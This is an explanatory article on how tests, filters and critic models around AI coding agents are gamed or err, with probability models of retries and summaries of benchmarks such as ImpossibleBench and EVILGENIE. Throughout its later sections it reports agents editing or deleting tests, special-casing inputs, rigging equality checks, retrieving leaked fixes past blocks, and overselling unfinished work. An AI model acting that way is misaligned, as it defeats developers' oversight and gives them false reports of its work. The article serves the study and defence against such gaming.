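# How automated checks around AI coding agents are gamed, cause new errors, and sometimes help

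## Agents, scaffolds and checks

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a file editor, reads the result, and decides what to do next. The model itself only produces text, so it needs software to supply its tools, instructions and feedback. This software is called the scaffold, or by many developers the harness. Most scaffolds also contain checks, which are automatic procedures that assess what the agent has done or is about to do. Examples include a test suite, a text filter, and a second model that reviews the work. A check stands in for a person's judgement of whether the work is good, but measures only part of what that person wanted.

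The vocabulary is new. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits an early-2026 series from the software company LangChain with popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs, and "harness" for the program that then runs it. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), this distinction doesn't hold in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding and extending what the developer assembled.

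### One small job

Suppose a billing application has a function, `parse_date`, that turns the text customers type into dates. A British customer types 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and gets an invoice dated 4 March. The developer asks an agent to make `parse_date` read the day first for British accounts, leave American accounts unchanged, and correct the help page, which tells everyone to put the month first.

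*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex would handle such a request, and all agents use the same basic loop. The scaffold joins the request to its standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, such as a search for every file that mentions `parse_date`, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the text so far, and sends the longer text back. One request can take hundreds of these rounds. Here the agent finds that the parser ignores the account's country, adds a branch for British accounts, and tests the change on a few dates. Then the model sends a message instead of a tool call ("British dates now parse day-first"), and control returns to the developer.

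Nothing in that loop tests whether the agent's closing message is true. The work ends through model judgement, which is the model's own decision, based on the whole context, about whether the work is right. That context includes the request, the files the agent opened, the output of its commands, its own edits and any wrong assumptions it made along the way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

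Developers who want more than model judgement add checks, and these meet the date-parser job at different moments.

A filter can check a command before it runs using a regex (regular expression), a pattern that matches text by its form. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are procedures that the scaffold runs at fixed points. Anthropic documents a hook that reads each shell command and blocks any containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If the date-parser agent tried to clear out old build files that way, the scaffold would block the command and show the model the reason. The hook even blocks the command in Anthropic's walkthrough, which deletes a temporary build folder and is probably harmless. Anthropic says the advantage of hooks is that they always run, whereas otherwise the user depends on the model choosing to act. For decisions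 that need judgement, it offers hooks that ask a model.

The test suite checks the code whenever the agent or the scaffold runs it. One test might require the code to read 03/04/2026 as 3 April for a British account, and another might require it to read the same text as 4 March for an American account. Neither test covers the help page.

A critic, a separate model that inspects the work and returns findings, could notice the old instruction still on the help page and report it to the agent for repair. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design in which the critic starts in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes, and in some versions with the full record of the run. It can run its own checks in the agent's workspace but has no permission to modify the work.

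The completion gate runs when the agent tries to finish. A gate is a check that must pass before the work is accepted or the agent can finish. Here, the scaffold would run the tests after the model's closing message, and if any failed, it would send the failures back to the model and continue the loop. Zhang and colleagues use "completion gate" more broadly, including for gates that measure nothing and only prompt the agent to review its changes or run checks before it stops. Once the work passes the gate, either the developer reads and accepts the change, or a project rule accepts it without anyone reading it.

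### What a scaffold does with a verdict

A check comes under pressure when its result influences which code gets written or kept. The work then begins to follow the proxy, which is what the check measures, rather than what the user wants. A developer who runs the tests once on finished code and only reads the result puts no pressure on them, because the result doesn't change the code.

The mildest use of a check is usually to give the agent feedback while it works. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes test failures, type errors and analysis warnings as observations that guide the agent's next action. A failing test for 3 April, for example, helps by pointing to the faulty branch. But passing the test also becomes a goal, and the agent can keep changing the code until the failure goes away without understanding what caused it.

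A gate makes passing a check mandatory. Work that fails goes back for another attempt, so the loop ends at the first version that passes, regardless of why it passed.

With selection, the scaffold instead has the agent write, say, twenty versions of the parser and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the agent never saw the check while writing them, the scores depend partly on luck, so picking the highest score partly selects for luck.

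In training, the verdict becomes a reward. Developers run the model on many tasks and adjust it to make behaviour that earned a pass more likely. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's AI models, describes such a set-up in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Its tasks come from real changes to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a script passes or fails each attempt, which determines the reward. The team requires every script to fail the broken code and pass the repaired code, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee that the script matches the written task. If a bad parser earns a pass, training reinforces whatever behaviour produced it. The model then repeats that behaviour in other people's projects, so an error in a training check does more lasting damage than the same error in one developer's gate.

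These uses can't be strictly ranked by how much pressure they put on a check. A gate that allows five hundred retries may push harder than a choice between two candidates, because the pressure depends on how much search precedes the verdict. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes this point about proxies in general: the harder anyone optimises a proxy, the more its flaws matter.

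### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can err in two directions. One is false acceptance, where it passes bad work. Suppose the only British date in the test suite is 25/12/2026. A parser that tries month-first, and swaps the numbers only if that fails, will get this date right because there is no twenty-fifth month. The suite will pass the parser even though it reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April.

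A false rejection occurs when a check fails good work. For example, a test might require the exact error text "Invalid date" when the repaired parser returns "Not a valid date". Anthropic reports from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task calls for a script without naming a file path but the tests assume a particular one. In a less clear-cut example from Anthropic, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a simulated flight-booking task and failed the evaluation as written. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, but the airline might agree with the failing grade.

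The more common terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous because people disagree about what counts as a positive. In *The Verification Horizon*, a false positive is an incorrect solution that passes the tests. When programmers talk about a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, a false positive is a warning about code that is fine, which is the opposite error. How far to trust a pass depends on both error rates and on how often the agent produces good work.

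### Goodhart's law

The idea that pressure spoils a measure is called Goodhart's law, a name from monetary economics. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated it in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* calls this a "jocular footnote" and explains its origin. Goodhart had helped show that the public's demand for money, measured narrowly (M1) or broadly (£M3), had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge, but within a couple of years the £M3 relation had broken down, while the M1 relation stayed stable. In other developed countries in 1972–74, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.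 Critics blamed lax policy for the British case, while Goodhart mostly blamed new rules that set banks competing for deposits. The comparison between a targeted measure and one left alone is still useful, and software researchers make a similar one with held-out tests, which the agent never sees, to find out whether passing the visible tests meant anything.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which included the words "tend to". A test suite can still give developers a good deal of information after it becomes a target.

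Manheim and Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms. The person who sets the measure (their "regulator") is the developer here.

| Variant | How the proxy and the goal come apart | On the date-parser job |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses noise | The best of twenty parsers owes part of its lead to guesses that happened to suit the test dates |
| Extremal | Heavy selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | After hundreds of repairs the parser is a chain of special cases that passes every test and fails on the dates next to them |
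| Causal | The regulator acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and breaks the link | The developer has noticed that well-tested code has fewer bugs and demands thirty more tests; the agent writes thirty trivial ones |
| Adversarial | Another actor with different aims exploits the measure | The agent edits the failing test to expect the date that the parser already returns |

In the regressional case, the score is M = G + X, where G is real quality and X is random noise. If G and X are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the winner's lead over the field is luck. With more candidates, the winner tends to be better, but its score also tends to overstate its quality by more. The top scorer still has the highest expected quality, and someone who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score to correct for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019),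 an overview of theoretical problems about agents, therefore treats this as apparently the easiest variant to overcome. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

Training a model to pass tests closely fits a case that Manheim and Garrabrant include in the adversarial variant. They call it the cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In such cases, the regulator uses an incentive to add the measure to the agent's existing goals. This requires much less than the adversarial variant otherwise seems to need, which is an agent with aims of its own, and it is contestable whether language models have such aims.

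*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when a model optimises against a learned score. It left out adversarial gaming of the score because its models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were. By June 2026, *The Verification Horizon* had listed tampering with tests and evaluation scripts among the behaviours of a Qwen model on its training tasks.

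### Three failures behind the same pass

A developer may find that British dates still go wrong, or that the help page never changed, even though every test passed. Any of three failures could explain this.

The check itself may be wrong, a problem that better tests solve. A bad date parser would pass a test suite whose only British date is 25/12/2026, whether the parser came from an agent that honestly tried to fix it or from a careless human.

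Or the agent may have defeated the check, for example by rewriting the expected date or adding a line that recognises the test's input and returns the answer it wants. This is called gaming, or reward hacking, which means getting a check to pass without doing the task. The term implies nothing about the model's intentions. Extra tests help less here if the agent can edit them too, so remedies focus more on what the agent can see and change.

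In the remaining case, the tests are sound and the agent passed them honestly. The parser now gets dates right for both kinds of account, but the help page still tells British customers to put the month first. The tests covered only the parser, and someone, or an automated gate, took a pass to mean that the whole request was complete. Repairing the tests won't fix this; the work has to be checked against what the developer asked for.

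*The Verification Horizon* draws part of this distinction by separating passive passes, which result from gaps in the tests, from those an agent gets by actively exploiting a leak. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards because tests normally check only the final code. An agent that copied the fix from a later version of the project may submit the same patch as one that worked it out, and only the record of the commands each agent ran shows the difference.

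## How retries turn small checking errors into accepted failures

How much a pass is worth depends on the check's false acceptance rate a, its false rejection rate r, and the success rate p, which is the chance that one attempt by the agent is correct. A correct attempt passes with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a, so dividing the correct passes by all passes gives

P(correct | pass) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

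If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on an easy task, 1,000 attempts produce 600 correct results and 400 wrong ones. A check that accepts 20% of wrong results (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (r = 0.1) passes 540 of the correct results and 80 of the wrong ones, so about 87% of passes are correct. On a hard task where the agent succeeds 10% of the time, a check with the same error rates passes 90 correct results and 180 wrong ones, so only 33% of passes are correct. A developer who came to trust the check on easy tasks would be wrong about two-thirds of its passes on hard ones.

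The formula applies Bayes' theorem, which also explains why most positive results for a rare disease can be false alarms. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, derives the formula for a check that never rejects a correct answer and proves that the share of passes that are false always rises as the model's success rate falls.

### Retrying until the check passes

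On the hard task, a single attempt ends in a correct pass 9% of the time, a false pass 18% of the time and a rejection 73% of the time. If the scaffold stops after a rejection, the developer at least knows that the job isn't done. If it sends the work back for another attempt, that attempt is more likely to end in a false pass than a correct one.

| Attempts allowed on the hard task | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted |
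|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| 5 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Retries produce nearly four times as much correct work here, but they multiply false passes by the same factor, so a pass is still correct only a third of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves more generally that the chance of ending with correct work is P(correct | pass) multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. Retries can raise the second factor to 100% but don't change the first, so the chance of ending with correct work can't exceed P(correct | pass).

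When tasks vary in difficulty, a pass on a late attempt is less likely to be correct than a pass on an early one. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. A pass on the first attempt is correct about 71% of the time. Most of the easy tasks soon pass and aren't retried, so by the fifth attempt nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and a pass is correct only about 41% of the time.

### When attempts are not independent

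All of this assumes that p, a and r are the same for every attempt at a task, regardless of what happened in earlier attempts. Real agents break that assumption in two ways, with different effects.

Retries help less when a model repeats its mistakes. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Estimating the effect of retries on a task therefore requires the success rate for that task, and an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. Repeated mistakes also slow the growth in false passes. An agent that submits the same wrong code every time gets the same verdict from the same tests, so its false passes on the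 hard task stay at 18%.

The other is feedback. Suppose the agent learns from the failure messages what the check accepts but nothing about the task, so that a rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while p stays at 0.1. Then only 14% of passes are correct, and with unlimited retries the agent ends with wrong work 86% of the time. Developers supply feedback because they expect it to raise p too, and it often does. But p would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.25 to bring the share of correct passes back to one in three.

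Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured something close to this on 449 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate a patch and a test for each issue, then ran hidden tests to see which patches really worked. Of the 229 patches that passed the generated test at first, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For the other 220 issues, a loop showed the model the test and its output and let it revise the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds. Only 22 patches then passed, and 14 of those (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. Feedback may explain only part of the increase, because those 220 issues were probably harder, which would itself make a passing patch less likely to be correct. When the model couldn't see the generated test and learned only whether it had passed, 8 of the 14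 patches that passed were still wrong.

### Retries on coding benchmarks

In 2024, many researchers hoped that a weak model with enough attempts could match a strong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. For several weaker models, programs that passed the check were correct less often than unchecked first attempts by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and no number of retries could close that gap.

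Stroebl and colleagues report all the numbers needed for the formula for Llama 3.1 8B. On HumanEval, 58% of exercises were easy for the model (87% success per attempt) and 42% were hard (13%). The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. At those rates, 96% of accepted programs would be correct on the easy exercises and 37% on the hard ones. Per 100 exercises, one attempt at each would yield 56 correct programs and 11 wrong ones that pass the tests. Unlimited retries would raise those totals to 72 and 28, adding 16 correct programs and 17 wrong ones.

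Whether more retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a hidden bug does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they examined, even if computing was free. When they assumed less harm, some models did best with many more attempts. The exercises were small and the models are old, so the finding that there is a limit is more reliable than the specific figure of five.

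Iyengar later reanalysed the HumanEval data for 17 models and found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. The share that pass, a, was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' passes are less trustworthy, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a = 0.31, about 97% of its passes are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a = 0.015, about 88% of its passes are correct. Because a depends on the model as well as the test suite, a developer who measures it and then upgrades to a stronger model has to measure it again.

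Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to share a budget of retries among many tasks, using stored attempts at mathematics, programming and formal proofs. On workloads where models succeeded only 1–9% of the time, a good plan kept its advantage when the check wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers. The advantage almost vanished when the check wrongly accepted 5% of incorrect answers, because each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If an agent makes sixteen attempts at a task it can't do, that 5% rate gives a 56% chance that at least one wrong answer passes. Bae's advice to spend little on hopeless tasks would save computing even with a perfect check, and it also prevents false passes when the check is imperfect.

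### Picking the highest score

In a method called best-of-n, a scaffold keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. The gap between that candidate's score and its quality can grow with n, even when the agent isn't trying to fool the scorer.

Part of the gap between the top-scoring candidate's score and its real quality is luck, which is the regressional case of Goodhart's law. If the noise in the score varies as much as real quality does, the top scorer of 20 candidates scores about 2.6 standard deviations of quality above the average candidate but is only about 1.3 better in real quality. With 1,000 candidates, those figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. Real quality still improves with more candidates, so luck alone is no reason to generate fewer.

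For the winner to get worse, the scorer has to fail in a particular way at the top of its range. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI produced the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human opinions are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences and then picked the best of n answers written by a language model. As n grew, the "human" score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. The curve fitted

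R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

R is the gain in the "human" score, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model usually writes. R peaks at d = α/2β. The distance d grows slowly with the number of candidates, n, from about 1.9 for 100 candidates to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it at 60,000. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any that the scorer had learned from. For example, a scorer might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so the answers they chose got worse more slowly.

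A stand-in for human taste is a long way from a test suite, but a similar pattern appears on problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain it as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. With few candidates, the averages decide the contest. With many, the extremes decide it, and more of the extremes are wrong. If both sets of scores follow normal curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

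n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a difference in means of 1.5, this comes to about 90 candidates. Raising the difference in means to 2 moves it to about 3,000. When Yano and colleagues ran real reward models on mathematics and programming problems, correct answers had the higher average and wrong answers often had the wider spread. Accuracy fell with n in some of these settings and kept rising or levelled off in others.

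True quality can decline as best-of-n selection gets stronger, but it doesn't always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so a developer with some reliably marked examples can find the best stopping point fairly easily. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and human marking that more sampling did not close.

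A search that builds new attempts from its highest-scoring earlier ones can find a checker's flaws faster than independent attempts would. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. Some conditions had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the checks tested them only at selected points. AlphaEvolve found "solutions" that exploited such shortcuts.

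### How accurate a check must be

The obvious reply to all this is that a good enough check makes retries pay, and the formula agrees. For 90% of passes to be correct on the hard task, with r still at 0.1, we need

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9a) = 0.9, so a ≈ 0.011

On the hard task, the check can let through only about one wrong attempt in ninety, compared with 15% on the easy task. With a check that meets the stricter standard, unlimited retries raise the chance of ending with correct work on the hard task from 9% to 90%, after ten attempts on average. Formal proof checkers accept essentially no wrong proofs, so a model can keep trying for as long as the budget lasts. For ordinary code, one way to reduce the share of wrong attempts accepted is to add a second check that catches different mistakes.

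Reducing false rejections hardly helps, since a would still have to be about 0.012 even with r = 0. A false rejection mostly just leads to another attempt when retries are available, but it can make the whole task fail when they aren't. Iyengar studied an agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, with a language model deciding which patches to accept. When the agent had one attempt per issue, filtering its patches cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again.

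*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n. Scorers that are far from perfect can still be useful. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench, the best result at the time, by having a model compare complete runs and choose one. Given a successful and a failed run at the same task, their scorer picked the successful one up to 78% of the time. Perfect selection from all the runs on the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%.

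*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a smaller benefit on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of them on average without a checker. It solved 76.2% when a checker chose among three candidate actions at every step, at about twice the cost, and 76.0% with five candidates. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Always choosing a correct run when one of three complete runs was correct would have raised the score to 82.2%, so the agent was already producing correct solutions that a better checker could have found.

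## Agents that defeat the tests

An agent with a command line can change more than the code under test, and some of those changes make the tests pass whether or not the code works. The false acceptance rate then depends on what the agent does as well as on how good the tests are. The retry calculation leaves this out because it assumes that wrong code passes only by accident.

Suppose someone on the date-parser job has mistyped a test, so that it requires 03/04/2026 to come out as 5 April for a British account. No correct parser can pass. The agent could report the mistake, or it could get a pass by gaming the suite. Researchers have mostly seen four kinds of gaming:

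- **Changing the tests.** The agent rewrites the expected date to match whatever its parser returns, or deletes the test.
- **Special-casing.** The agent adds a line that recognises 03/04/2026 and returns 5 April, while every other date goes through the normal code.
- **Interfering with the comparison.** The parser returns an object that counts as equal to any date, or keeps track of how often the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly.
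- **Retrieving the answer.** If the project's maintainers fixed the same bug long ago, the agent finds their fix and copies it.

Retrieval is the hardest of these to see afterwards, because the copied code is correct and passes held-out tests too.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) planted mistakes like the mistyped date in test suites to measure how often agents game the tests. It started from 103 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value. In the "conflicting" version, it added a copy of an existing test with a different expected value, so that no consistent program could pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept only altered tests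 that both the project's real fix and the untouched code failed.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. Any pass therefore counts as gaming, so nobody has to judge each case.

OpenAI's GPT-5 gamed 76% of the one-off versions of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions. Claude Opus 4.1 gamed 50% of the conflicting versions and OpenAI's o3 gamed 49%, while GPT-4.1 gamed them so rarely that the researchers had only 13 examples to classify. More capable models generally gamed the tests more often, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 gamed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. It had no tools in those runs, so it had no test file to edit. Adding tools raised the rate for most models.

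Editing a wrong test is often sensible. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, reversed a faulty test and left a comment arguing, with some justification, that the original made no sense in Python. A developer might have welcomed that change as a suggestion, but the instructions had ruled it out. The other methods are harder to defend. GPT-5 passed one contradictory test by creating a value that counted as equal to any text, which nobody would want in a real project.

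The models also gamed the tests in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their gamed passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used test edits, special cases, rigged comparisons and stored state, each more than 14% of the time. A defence that works against one model may therefore do little to stop another.

### What reduced the gaming

Zhong and colleagues tried several defences, and their effects varied widely. On the contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 still gamed the tests more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked for a function matching the specification and forbade changing the tests. When the prompt also told the model to stop at a flawed test and explain the flaw, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and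 Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who tried a prompt on small exercises could badly overestimate how well it would work in a large project.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a newer trial, also found that prompts reduce gaming without ending it. The trial tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts, the strictest of which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Gaming fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under that prompt, and the remaining gaming shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. Four models gamed more under the strictest prompt, but each model tried each exercise only once per prompt (1,518 runs in total), so chance could explain some of those increases.

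Hiding the tests brought gaming in *ImpossibleBench* close to zero, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only kept most of that feedback. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mainly by editing them, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing code that special-cased the test inputs.

Averaged over the models, repeated submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the gaming rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. These increases can't be subtracted from each other, because most real tasks have no contradictory tests. They show that failure messages can lead an agent to game the tests as well as to repair the code.

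The option to stop worked better for some models. Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. I think the GPT-5 and o3 results are evidence against blaming the model alone for gaming.

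 The scaffold had given those models no way to finish early except by passing, and most of the gaming disappeared once it did.

### Three ways to detect gaming

In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which passes came from gaming. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect it, using 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything there. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, looked for edits to the test files, and had model graders read each solution. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

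Nine of the problems had flawed tests, which contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents gamed the tests far more often on these problems than on the 145 with sound tests.

| Number of problems | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming, 145 sound problems | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gaming, 9 flawed problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
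| Partial solutions, 145 sound problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |

A partial solution handles some inputs properly and guesses the rest. One program by Claude Code computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count partial solutions as undesirable but not as gaming, since they might be the agent's best effort. Of Claude Code's 30 partial solutions, 24 failed the visible tests.

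Held-out tests detected gaming poorly. On the sound problems, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of those were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed both sets because the held-out tests missed the same flaws as the visible ones. Catching the four honest failures is still useful to a developer who only wants working code.

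Edit detection had the opposite problem. Only Gemini CLI changed the test files, and in five of its six cases it deleted them after passing the tests, probably to tidy up. The method also can't detect special cases written into the solution.

The model graders did best, and adding held-out tests helped little. But people reviewed mainly the solutions that some automatic method had flagged, so gaming that escaped every method could have gone uncounted. Each problem also fitted in a single file. When Zhong and colleagues had models read records of gamed runs, the models caught 86–89% of those on contest problems but only 42–65% of those on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified satisfying an incorrect test as "backward compatibility", and the grader accepted that.

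### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks built from old bugs can be gamed because the answers already exist somewhere. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks. Its score of roughly 64% would have topped the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. The model's copies of the projects still contained their later history, including the fixes, and it had learned to look there.

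After Poolside removed that history, agents went to the projects' public pages on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and sites that distribute finished software packages. Blocking the whole web would have made some tasks that require downloads impossible. Instructing agents not to copy existing solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

Some cases were also hard to classify. On one graphics task, an agent found a well-known program that solved a similar problem and drew on it, as a human programmer might. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should be secure by design, but designers still have to decide what agents may look up.

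In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. A second model audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Cursor then removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point, and scores for OpenAI's models generally fell less than those for the newest Claude models.

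Opus 4.8 used retrieved fixes on about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when the routes were closed. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to ordinary documentation, so it is an imperfect measure of how much copying had inflated the score.

### Is retrieval a habit learned in training?

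Blocking access to the answers doesn't stop agents from searching for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, searching the project's history, then its underlying storage, then the rest of the file system. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui considers this a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers, and "not a sign of intelligence".

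The Poolside episode supports the first half of that claim. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made retrieval more common when retrieval earned a pass. But rewards don't always have this effect. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploit rates among 13 models ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developer also uses reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce gaming, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily after training on examples.

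Gui's experiment can't settle the matter, because it used finished models whose training differed in many ways. A better test would train two copies of one model, one with leaks and one without, and compare them on new problems.

The second half of the claim is weaker, because carrying out a learned habit can still take intelligence. In one run that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with a program already installed on the machine. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and began looking for the fix. Training may have rewarded the search, but the agent still had to work out that a fix existed.

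### Rates in real use

These benchmarks measure what agents do when gaming is tempting or is the only way to pass. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A model grader checked the sessions for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens testing or review without permission, and "overselling", in which it makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. In one case of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

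| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

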